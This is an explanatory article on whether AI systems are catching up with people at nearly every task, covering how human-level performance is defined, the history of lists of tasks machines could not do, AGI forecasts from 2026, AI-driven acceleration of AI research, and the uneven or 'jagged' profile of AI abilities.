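# Whether AI is catching up with people at nearly every task, and what that would show

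## What it means for AI to match people at a task

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work for which people need their minds, such as translating a letter, planning a route or proving a theorem. Since the field began, people have listed things that AI will never do. Machines now do many of the things on the early lists, and in recent years they have learned to do listed tasks at an increasing rate. Are AI systems closing the gap to human performance on nearly all tasks? And if only a few unsolved tasks are left, what would that show? Some people infer that AI will soon be better than humans at everything. Others infer that people will lose control of AI, so that they can no longer direct, correct or stop the systems that matter to them.

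Both questions turn on what "matching people" means, and people use the phrase for several quite different things.

### The basic terms

A task is a piece of work with a stated goal and a way to judge whether someone has met it. For example, a shop owner may need receipts sorted for a tax return. The goal is to put every receipt into the right expense category, and an accountant can check the result. "Run the shop well" is not yet a task in this sense, because nobody has said what would count as having done it.

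A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. For example, somebody could collect 1,000 receipts, have accountants agree on the right category for each, and award a point for every receipt sorted correctly. The human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Suppose twenty bookkeepers, each given a day, get 94% right on average (all figures in this example are invented). The baseline would change if the bookkeepers had only an hour, or if the receipts were sorted by people who had never kept books.

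The gap is the difference between the human baseline and the AI system's score on the same tasks. If the bookkeepers score 94% and the AI system scores 88%, the gap is six points. The system reaches parity when its score equals the baseline. Even then, it may make different mistakes from the bookkeepers. Their errors may come from smudged receipts, while the AI system reads those receipts easily but records rent as a stationery expense.

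A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates one system from another. If five systems all score 98% or 99%, and the accountants disagree about the receipts the systems miss, the benchmark is no longer useful for comparing them. The shop owner may still have a lot of trouble using these systems on next year's receipts.

A harness is the software around an AI model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. A language model alone takes in text or images and produces text. To work through a set of scans, it needs software that feeds it the scans, keeps a record of its earlier decisions and writes the results into a spreadsheet. The same model can do well in one harness and badly in another, so a score measures the model and harness together.

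A list of unsolved tasks contains tasks that people could do and AI systems could not when somebody drew it up. The opposite extreme is uniform superiority, which means that AI performs better than people on every task, not only on average. The shop owner has other jobs besides the receipts, such as ordering stock, writing to suppliers and calming angry customers. A system that is far better than people at all of these except calming angry customers would have a high average but not uniform superiority, and the shop would still need a person for that job.

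### Four things "human level" can mean

The sentence "AI has matched people at sorting receipts" could be any of four claims:

- AI matches an average adult. Most adults have never kept books and might get 70% right.
- AI matches a working expert, here the bookkeeper at 94%.
- AI matches the best person alive, who might get 98%.
- AI matches all people working together. They could divide up the box, check one another's work, telephone the suppliers about the smudged receipts and get a ruling from the tax office on the doubtful ones.

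A system that scores 95% does better than the average adult and the typical bookkeeper, but not as well as the best bookkeeper or the profession as a whole. Whether a headline saying AI had reached "human level" at bookkeeping would be true depends on which comparison the writer meant.

The average adult is a weak standard for anything that takes training. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, an essay on where AI advances fastest, gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for specialists. A typical adult probably could not answer any of its questions. But a typical adult outside Canada cannot name the leaders of the ten Canadian provinces either, and nobody would call a person who can name them superhuman. The essay proposes a stricter rule, under which an AI system is superhuman at an exam if no single person could do better, even after careful preparation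 that may include practice on similar problems but not on the actual questions.

Matching the best person alive at a task is a lower standard than matching people working together. Humanity's Last Exam covers many fields, and no one person knows more than a few of them. But people wrote the answer key, so between them they already knew the answers. An AI system could beat every individual expert on such an exam without giving any answer that was new to humanity. An exam with a human-written key therefore cannot show that AI is better than people jointly. Games and open problems in mathematics can show this, because nobody has the answer in advance.

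The AI side of the comparison is just as easy to leave vague. When the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it ran on 480 custom-built chess chips, and the same essay suggests that Kasparov was in effect playing a large team. Stockfish, a free chess program, would now beat the champion Magnus Carlsen while running on a laptop. Neither program can do an unrelated task such as sorting a receipt. "AI is better than people at these hundred tasks" may mean that one system does all hundred, or that a hundred separate programs do one each. Only the single system resembles a person who can switch between jobs.

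### How people have drawn the list

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) responded to a family of objections with the form "you will never be able to make one to do X". Examples of X included having a sense of humour, learning from experience, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. People seldom supported these claims, and Turing thought they rested on an unconscious induction. A person sees thousands of machines, all of them ugly, narrow and useless for any purpose slightly different from their own, and concludes that machines must be like that. Turing compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly.

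Turing then took some of the entries separately. He treated the complaint that a machine cannot vary its behaviour much as a complaint about storage, since until shortly before 1950 a capacity of even a thousand digits was rare. The complaint that machines cannot make mistakes confused faults in the machine with false conclusions, and any machine that draws conclusions from limited evidence will sometimes draw false ones. He thought one might perhaps build a machine that enjoyed strawberries, but that the attempt would be idiotic. These replies did not prove that a machine would ever do any particular X, but they removed a bad reason for thinking that none could. The argument that machines will manage the remaining entries because they managed the earlier ones calls for the same caution, since it also generalizes from the machines seen so far.

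The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave a reason, which Turing had found missing, why certain entries should stay on the list. He was responding to predictions that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had made in 1957. Simon expected that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music of real aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) reviewed the results up to then and reported that the chess program Simon had helped to write had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

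Dreyfus held that these were more than early difficulties, because people process information in three ways that a digital computer cannot imitate. They have a marginal awareness of the whole situation that guides their attention ("fringe consciousness"), they distinguish the essential from the incidental, and they can tolerate ambiguity without first eliminating it. Dreyfus sorted intelligent activity into four types and judged that two did not require these abilities, so programmers could hope to reproduce them. He thought progress on the other two would require an entirely different kind of computer, and that the brain was the only known prototype. He later expanded the argument into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*.

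Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus kept mistaking his inability to imagine how a particular algorithm could do a job for a reason to believe that no algorithm could. The reply has held up for chess. Deep Blue was a digital computer, and although it won thirty years after Simon's deadline, it did so by searching through enormous numbers of moves, with nothing that Dreyfus would have recognised as fringe consciousness.

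Dreyfus's paper includes a warning from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel that has held up better than the paper's own theory. Looking back on early machine translation research, Bar-Hillel observed that researchers had quickly solved many problems and felt that a working system was close. But they had solved the simplest problems first, and the "few" that remained were, in his words, "very hard indeed". The number of problems left is therefore a poor guide to how much work is left.

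In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape rather than a list. In his "landscape of human competence", quoted in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), arithmetic and rote memorization are lowlands, theorem proving and chess are foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are high peaks. Advancing computer performance is water that slowly floods the land. Moravec thought that the flood had reached the foothills and that, at the rate of the time, it would cover the peaks within another half century. The order is roughly the reverse of what people find difficult, an observation now called Moravec's paradox. The physicist Max Tegmark later drew the landscape, in which "elevation represents difficulty for computers", according to the caption reproduced in *AI* (2023).

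The caption makes part of the picture true by definition. If height means difficulty for computers, the peaks must flood last, and nobody can use the map to predict which tasks are peaks. A single waterline also implies that a system able to do one task can do everything lower down. But a system with uneven, or "jagged", abilities can be far above people at one task and far below them at another that looks much the same.

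Moravec's landscape shows only the tasks that people can do, though he wrote that the potential of computers extends over "a boundless expanse of tasks". *Human ≠ AGI* makes a similar objection to intelligence tests in general, including the Turing test. People build such tests out of things that people can do, as a drunkard looks for lost keys under the streetlight because the light is better there. A list of unsolved tasks has the same limit. When AI systems have solved the last one, we will know that they can do what people can do, but not how much more they can do.

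The inventor Ray Kurzweil presented this history in a cartoon of signs, each naming something that "only a human can" do, with many of the signs fallen to the floor. The cartoon is a fair record of what happened, but counting the signs gives playing chess the same weight as raising a child. A text from Kurzweil's company, Kurzweil Technologies (1996), said it would take at least a century from the late 1940s before anyone could seriously argue that computers had intellectual capabilities comparable to those of the human species. That is about when Moravec expected computers to match people at the hardest tasks. "The human species" could mean a typical person or all people together, and computers would match the two at different dates.

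### The AI effect

Kurzweil also predicted, in the late 1980s, that a computer would beat the world chess champion around 1998 and that people would think less of chess as a result. The tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine does it is called the AI effect. Turing had already noticed that people are not much impressed when told how a machine might do one of the things on the list, because they think the method must be mechanical and therefore "rather base".

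Part of the explanation is that machines tend to succeed in unfamiliar ways. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* compares them to an aeroplane, which is faster than the sprinter Usain Bolt, though nobody says that it is really running. Moravec added that a machine's stupidity elsewhere affects how people see what it does well. The public saw the first electronic calculators as "giant brains", and it is hard now to see them that way. Pride is probably another reason. Turing suspected that many people, especially intellectuals, want humans to be necessarily superior, and thought that they needed consolation more than refutation.

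The effect leads people to underrate progress because it hides the tasks that machines have learned to do. Someone who crosses "play chess" off a list of things machines cannot do, and then dismisses chess as mere calculation, is left with only the tasks that machines still cannot do. The list seems to count against AI as much as it did ten years earlier, although its contents have changed completely. People also add new tasks, often harder than the old ones, so someone who compares only the lengths of the old and new lists will see no progress.

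It can also push people who have noticed the habit into the opposite error of treating every demotion of a task as an excuse, when some demotions are correct. In 1957 it was reasonable to suppose that a machine able to beat the world chess champion would need much of what a clever person has, because a clever person uses general abilities to play. Deep Blue showed in 1997 that a machine can win without them. People learned something about chess from the match as well as about computers, and anyone who counts it as a full step towards human ability in general is overestimating the progress.

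People made errors of this kind out of enthusiasm long before Deep Blue. Dreyfus tells how the cyberneticist W. R. Ashby praised a geometry program for what he thought was a new proof that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles. Ashby said the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had failed to notice the proof, but Pappus had published it in about the year 300.

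## The case that almost no tasks will be left

People who expect the list of unsolved tasks to be nearly empty soon need not rely on the number of entries already crossed off. They can argue from how the entries came off:

1. AI systems now do many tasks that were out of their reach a few years ago.
2. Those tasks come from fields that have little to do with one another.
3. The methods behind the progress are general, and they are still improving.
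4. No remaining task has a known barrier of a different kind from those that AI has already overcome.
5. So the list of unsolved tasks will soon be nearly empty.

AI has a documented record of learning many tasks in several fields. The claim that its methods are general is about how they work, and it implies that whatever taught a model to write programs should, with different examples, teach it to read a floor plan. The claim that no special barrier exists is also about how the methods work, but it is harder to support because there could be an obstacle that nobody has noticed. "Still improving" is an extrapolation if it means that the methods will keep improving. "Soon" is also an extrapolation, since someone could accept both claims about how the methods work and still expect progress to take fifty years.

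### How fast the tasks have fallen

AI has progressed faster than most people predicted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against eighteen months of results and found that nearly all had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did somewhat better. Only the heads of AI companies overestimated it, though not by much. What they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

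Todd's forecasts were bolder than most, but AI progressed even faster. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

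This is strong evidence that AI is catching up with people quickly, but weaker evidence that it is doing so at every kind of task, because so much of it comes from mathematics and programming. The research group Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capability and found that progress had sped up on three of them, but these measures rely heavily on the same two subjects, in which answers are easy to check. Revenue reflects more kinds of work. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $100 billion a year by July 2026, while superforecasters had expected $90 billion by December. Even so, Todd sees no large effect on employment or economic output yet.

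Todd argued in March 2025 that four ways of improving AI would all keep working through 2028, and so far they have. Developers train models on more data, reward them for successful attempts at tasks (reinforcement learning), let them compute for longer before answering, and build better harnesses. None of the four is specific to one field. But reinforcement learning requires some way to tell whether an attempt succeeded, which is easier for a program that either runs or crashes than for a negotiation.

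### The remaining barriers, one by one

Drawing on machine translation, Bar-Hillel warned that the last few problems may be the hardest. The obvious response is to go through the remaining problems and assess how hard each one is. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) does this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do nearly all the mental work that people can. It relies on a definition that Khoja helped write, which divides human cognition into ten abilities. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% on that definition.

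Khoja and Hiscott sorted the advances still needed into three sizes. "Business-as-usual" research improves existing methods bit by bit. A "standard breakthrough" is comparable to OpenAI's first reasoning models of 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. A "paradigm shift" reshapes the field, as happened with the pretrained Transformer, the design behind today's language models. They judged that business-as-usual research would overcome every barrier but one, and that the remaining one probably needed only a standard breakthrough.

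Their reasons differ from barrier to barrier, and some are stronger than others. For visual reasoning, they could point to a trend. On part of a spatial reasoning benchmark called SPACE, a model from May 2024 scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests memory for the layout of a space, the same two models scored 38.8% and 59.7%. GPT-5 was still below people on both benchmarks, but a good part of the gap had closed in about fifteen months.

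In two other areas, another developer had already done better than the best-known model. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, while Anthropic's Claude models made things up much less often and came close to the human rate. A start-up called Sesame AI had better voice models than any of the large companies, which Khoja and Hiscott took as a sign that the large companies had given sound a low priority. These are good reasons for optimism, because a problem that one developer has largely solved probably doesn't require new science.

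Khoja and Hiscott also argued that one apparent weakness in reasoning was due to poor vision. Models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test made of visual patterns. When researchers described the same patterns in words, the top models gained 15 to 40 points and outscored most people. An engineer found something similar with the ARC-AGI puzzles, where enlarging a puzzle without changing its logic made models do much worse. If Khoja and Hiscott are right, better vision would remove two entries from the list.

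The argument is weakest for what researchers call world modelling, an intuitive grasp of how physical objects behave. IntPhys 2, a benchmark from Meta, tests whether models can tell if the events in a video could really happen. The best models did only slightly better than chance, so there was no trend to extend. Khoja and Hiscott answered that general progress is "a tide that lifts many boats" and that large gains would not surprise them. But their answer assumes that the methods behind this progress are general enough to work for world modelling, which is the point in dispute. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, whom they cite, has argued that world modelling may take more fundamental advances.

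The exception is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience, on which both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero. Developers freeze a model's weights, its internal settings, after training, so it begins each new session with what Khoja and Hiscott call "amnesia". A model can work around this by rereading a long record of past events, but they thought that impractical over weeks or months. They argue that one ordinary breakthrough would be enough, mainly because the problem was getting attention and because Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said that several ideas close to existing ones might work. Heavy investment makes a solution more likely, but it is weak evidence of how difficult the problem is.

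They concluded that "we are a standard breakthrough and business-as-usual research away from AGI". Khoja put the chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030.

Such a model might still fail at some important tasks. The ten abilities count equally, so a system could score 95% with half of one ability missing. If the missing half were continual learning, the system might be unable to do any job that a person learns over months. Todd guesses in *Do we already have AGI?* that even 100% would not be enough, because some abilities are hard to benchmark. The definition also covers only mental abilities, so even a system that scored 100% might not be able to do a plumber's work.

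### The forecasts of late 2026

Several prominent people and groups now expect something like AGI within about three years. Their predictions differ, and some, if they came true, would leave many more tasks unsolved than others.

The boldest forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), all the contributors expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

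In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance that "minimal AGI" would arrive before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, expects AGI within two to three years, the Free Press Journal reported that October in *'It's Soon'*. Larger groups of experts have given much later dates. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares the short forecasts with a spring 2026 survey of LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a large 2023 survey of AI researchers.

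| Forecaster | What would have to exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI researchers that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg | An agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do | 65% before 2028 |
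| Demis Hassabis | A system with the full range of human mental abilities | Two to three years from October 2026 |
| LEAP panel | AI better than the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |

Legg's target is roughly the ability of an average adult. A system could meet it and still fail at most things that take years of training, so there would still be tasks that people do better. Legg uses "full AGI" for a system that could also produce a new scientific theory or compose a symphony. He expects it three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Hassabis's target is closer to full AGI. He has suggested testing whether a system that knew only what people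 knew in 1911 could work out general relativity.

Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement. The LEAP panel's target is in some ways easier than the AI Futures Project's, since AI can fail at a tenth of the tasks and still meet it, yet the panel's median forecast is more than twenty years later. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

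The AI Futures Project estimated its dates in several ways. One method extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line until AI matches the best researchers at "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing which experiments to run, and gives a date in the second half of 2027. Another extends workers' reports of how much AI speeds them up, and gives mid-2028. A third uses Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI already does, and gives late 2027. The group also ran its full model, keeping only the runs that matched the latest estimate of how much AI is speeding up research, and got a median of February 2027. Several of these methods start from recent data about one company, Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

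All three short forecasts have moved closer within a year. Legg's earlier figure was 50%, and Todd reports that Hassabis said in early 2026 that AGI "could arrive in 5 years". In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming at an AI company from late 2029 to mid-2028. But many experts had lengthened their timelines in 2025, shortly before the mood reversed, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* Forecasts that shift by years on a few months of evidence are a rough guide at best, though the recent evidence has mostly favoured short timelines.

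### AI that does AI research

The shortest forecasts also assume that AI which can do AI research will speed up the automation of the remaining tasks. Researchers think of ways to improve a model, write the code to test them and run experiments. If AI systems take over this work, a company can try many more ideas each month, and the improved models then do the research better still. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which this loop compresses many years of progress into months. The AI doing the research would not need to be good at a task such as calming angry customers, as long as it could build a successor that was.

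The main evidence that the loop has started comes from METR, which evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further speed-up over the next year. The AI Futures Project now infers from METR's work that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. This surprised the project, because its most aggressive model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance.

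The estimate is uncertain. It comes from Anthropic's version of a capability index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central figure of 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Outsiders cannot check the rest of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

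Another dispute concerns how much of the speed-up is really due to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that ideas are of little use without computers to test them on. Tadepalli borrows a simple formula in which the rate of progress in software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

If AI doubles the amount of research labour while the company's computing power stays the same, progress becomes only about 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55). Doubling the rate of progress through labour alone would take about three and a half times as much labour. Doubling both labour and computing power would double the rate. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would have every reason to buy more computing power for them, and that allowing for this brings AI's share of the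 speed-up below half.

A defender of METR's figure could reply that AI still deserves some credit for purchases that would not have been worthwhile without it. But a feedback loop that needs more chips in each round can run only as fast as a company can get them, and AI cannot yet produce chips by reasoning alone. On this view, AI research would still speed up, but probably not enough to fit decades of progress into a year.

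The forecasts depend on the loop to different degrees. Khoja and Hiscott do not use it, and Khoja's even odds for the end of 2028 rest on ordinary research and a single breakthrough. The AI Futures Project's date for an AI researcher depends on it only partly, because its straight-line method assumes no further acceleration and still gives 2027, although it extends a recent pace that AI may already have raised. The forecast of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028 depends on the loop almost entirely, since it leaves only months between automating AI research and automating nearly all other mental work. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that this step would be quick, but puts the chance of an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Legg's gap of three to six years between minimal and full AGI suggests a much weaker loop.

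### What would count against it

The simplest test of these predictions is whether they come true on time. If no company has anything close to an automated AI researcher by the end of 2028, the AI Futures Project will have been wrong, and Mowshowitz says he would be surprised, though not shocked. Anthropic's prediction that "powerful AI" will arrive by early 2027 can be tested sooner, and according to an analysis from Redwood Research, it will probably be clearly false by the middle of that year. Missed dates would weaken the claim that AI will do nearly every task soon, but they wouldn't refute the claims about how that would happen. Simon's prediction that AI would become world chess champion, for example, came true thirty years after his deadline.

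If general methods improve every ability, then no ability should stall for long while the others improve. If several new generations of models still did little better than chance at judging physical events, or still could not learn a job over months, that would suggest a barrier of the kind that, according to the argument, nobody has found. One such failure would be stronger evidence against the mechanism than slow progress across the board.

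Models could also reach the top scores on benchmarks without the list of tasks that people still do better getting much shorter. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated rate, usually 50%, based on how long they take a skilled person. According to *METR Time Horizons*, this horizon has been doubling every three and a half months, and at least one of three things must follow: the benchmarks could reach their limit without AGI, the pace could slow in 2026 or 2027, or AGI is on course for the late 2020s. Either of the first two would count against the argument that the list will keep shrinking.

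If AI is driving the speed-up in its own development, progress should keep accelerating even when a company's computing power grows no faster than before, and other developers that use AI heavily should see the same effect. Sarma and colleagues name two signs that would force people with long timelines to reconsider: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. People with short timelines should expect to see both soon, and should become less confident each year they don't.

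## The case that AI's abilities will stay uneven

The best version of the view that many tasks will stay unsolved accepts that AI has improved quickly in the last few years and disputes only how far the progress spreads. Developers improve models at particular tasks by giving them practice and examples, which are far easier to get for some tasks than for others. If a model's new skill at programming does little for its skill at calming angry customers, AI can move a long way ahead of people at some tasks while staying behind them at many others. Unlike Dreyfus, people who hold this view don't have to claim that any task is impossible for a computer, only that AI won't master all tasks at about the same time.

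### The jagged frontier

The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues describe in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). About half the consultants did 18 tasks involved in developing a new product. The others worked on a business problem using figures and interviews. In each half, one group worked without AI, a second could use GPT-4 (then the most capable model available), and a third could use GPT-4 and also got a short introduction to writing prompts for it.

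On the product tasks, the consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced clearly better work. On the business problem, 84% of the consultants without AI found the correct answer, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the introduction. Yet the answers written with AI scored higher for coherence, so a manager reading them would have had little warning that they were more likely to be wrong. The researchers called the boundary between what AI does well and what it does badly a "jagged technological frontier" because tasks that look equally hard to a professional can lie on opposite sides of it.

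The researchers chose the business problem because they expected it to be beyond GPT-4's abilities, so the result shows that such tasks existed in 2023, but not how common they were. It also measures people using AI rather than AI alone, and part of the loss came from consultants trusting the model too much.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, used the phrase "jagged intelligence" for the same unevenness in the models themselves. His example in an April 2026 talk, *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, was a model that can reorganise a 100,000-line program but advises someone to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, which would leave the car at home. Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, wrote that human intelligence is also jagged, in a different way. AI looks uneven partly because people measure it against their own mix of strengths and weaknesses, but most jobs were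 built around that mix.

### Practice, data and money

Karpathy argues in *Verifiability* (2025) that the best guide to whether today's methods can automate a job is whether a program can check the result. In the 1980s, the best guide was whether someone could write down the exact steps. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well only if the model can start again after each attempt, can practically make many attempts, and can be scored automatically.

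Sorting receipts meets these conditions once accountants have labelled a large set, but calming an angry customer meets none of them. Nobody can restore the customer's earlier mood for another try, each conversation takes several minutes, and no program can tell reliably whether the customer will come back. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan likewise argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that an AI system cannot write millions of legal arguments and get immediate, accurate feedback on each. For such tasks, developers have to rely on imitation or, as Karpathy puts it, keep their "fingers crossed" that skills learned elsewhere carry over.

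People who expect AI's abilities to stay uneven and people who expect it to catch up at nearly every task disagree mainly about how much training on one task improves performance on others. If practice at mathematics also made a model a better negotiator, it would hardly matter that nobody can score negotiations. Tasks that can't be checked now may also become checkable. A company could simulate customers and train another model to judge the conversations, though the judge would make mistakes. Karpathy's rule is therefore a better guide to which tasks AI will learn first than to which it will never learn.

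Training data are just as uneven. Programmers have put a huge amount of code online, but hardly anyone records how they handled a difficult meeting. GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5, which Karpathy attributes in his talk to OpenAI adding chess data to the training material. Someone who saw only the chess results might have taken them as evidence of a general improvement in reasoning.

Somebody at OpenAI also had to decide that chess was worth adding to the training mix. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach quotes Karpathy as saying that users are "at the mercy of" what the companies put into that mix. Companies build more training environments for skills they expect to be useful, so a task that is easy to check but that nobody will pay for may stay unsolved for years. Benchmarks distort the choice further. Almost all of them are checkable by construction, so developers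 can build training environments that closely resemble them and, in Karpathy's phrase, "grow jaggies to cover them". Scores then rise faster than ability at the work the benchmarks are meant to represent.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988, Moravec offered another explanation, based on evolution, for why computers were good at things that people find hard, such as checkers, and bad at the seeing and moving that a one-year-old can do. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined these skills so well that they feel effortless. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. It feels hard because people are not very good at it, which also makes it easier for a machine to match them.

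Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that how long ago an ability evolved cannot alone explain how hard it is for machines. Basic communication is old, but computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil adds that doing the task better must also have brought a large advantage in survival or reproduction. Communication doesn't meet this condition, because being good at it is of little use to an animal whose companions are bad at it.

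Erdil also points out that the human genome, with about 3 billion letters, cannot specify the strength of each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. Evolution can only have refined the brain's design and its way of learning, and each person has to learn the rest. Erdil estimates that by the age of 30, a brain has done the equivalent of 10²³ to 10²⁵ calculations. Leading AI systems already used at least that much computing power in 2024, and far more data, but were still worse than people at some tasks. The brain must therefore learn those tasks by better methods. On other tasks, plentiful data can make up for AI's cruder methods.

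Erdil suggests that people find the paradox surprising because they judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else. Almost everybody walks well, so walking looks easy. Erdil therefore expected AI to automate mathematical reasoning, programming, novel-writing and parts of senior management relatively early, and the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons late.

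AI did become good at mathematics and programming early, but Karpathy's rule about checkable tasks also predicts this, so it does not favour one explanation over the other. Writing novels and managing are a better test, because Erdil expected AI to do them early, while Karpathy expects creative and strategic work to lag.

Narayanan rejects the paradox because nobody has tested it, and the pattern may come from the tasks that researchers choose to discuss. Plenty of tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing noughts and crosses, and plenty are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers find neither kind interesting and leave both out. The remaining tasks are easy for one side and hard for the other, so the paradox seems to hold whether or not it is true of tasks in general.

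Narayanan also doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired worked only in small, closed worlds with complete rules, and reasoning about the real world needs common sense, which is hard for AI according to Moravec's paradox. Computer vision was a standard example of a hard task for AI until a breakthrough around 2012. Most of the scientific ideas behind it predated Moravec's book, but nobody had yet run them on graphics chips.

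This is a good argument against using the paradox to predict which tasks AI will fail at. It does not show that AI's abilities are even, and Narayanan does not think they are. Besides the lack of ways to check answers, he says AI is limited by existing knowledge, so it cannot quickly become superhuman at medicine if nobody knows enough medicine. But doctors face the same limit. It might stop AI from far surpassing them, but it is no reason to expect AI to fall short of them.

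### How a good average hides bad spots

The economist Joshua Gans has worked out what unevenness means for the people who use AI. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, pictures all possible tasks as points on a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer changes irregularly along the line, like a random walk, so the answer to one task is a good guide to its neighbours and a poor guide to tasks further off. The AI has the right answer at points scattered at random, on average λ of them per unit of length. Between two known points it makes the best guess it can, by drawing a straight line from one answer to the other. For a task at distance *a* from the known point on its left and *b* from the one on its right, the expected squared error is

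*ab* / (*a* + *b*).

The error is zero at the known points and greatest halfway between them. Averaged over a gap of length *X*, it comes to *X*/6.

Gans compares the gaps to the spans of a bridge. Suppose half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Similarly, a task is more likely to fall into a long gap than a short one, because long gaps take up more of the line. When the known points are scattered at random, this doubles the average error, from 1/(6λ) to 1/(3λ). A benchmark with one question for each gap would therefore make the AI look twice as reliable as its users find it.

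Gans gives each user a tolerance for error, *q*, which is high when mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. A user who cannot see the gaps has to trust the AI with everything or with nothing, and should adopt it only if *q* is at least 1/(3λ). A user who can tell which tasks lie near known points gains something even from an AI that fails this test, by using it only for those tasks. Users are therefore better off finding out where a system is reliable than relying on its average score. Gans shows that finding this out can take a long time when tasks differ from one another in many ways.

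Gans treats a larger model as one with more known points. Doubling their number shrinks the spans of the bridge to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the long ones. Scaling therefore shortens every gap without reducing relative unevenness. The shorter gaps still make the AI much more reliable. Gans's formulas imply that when an AI only just deserves blind trust, nearly 40% of tasks exceed the user's tolerance. With ten times as many known points, fewer than one task in 40,000 does.

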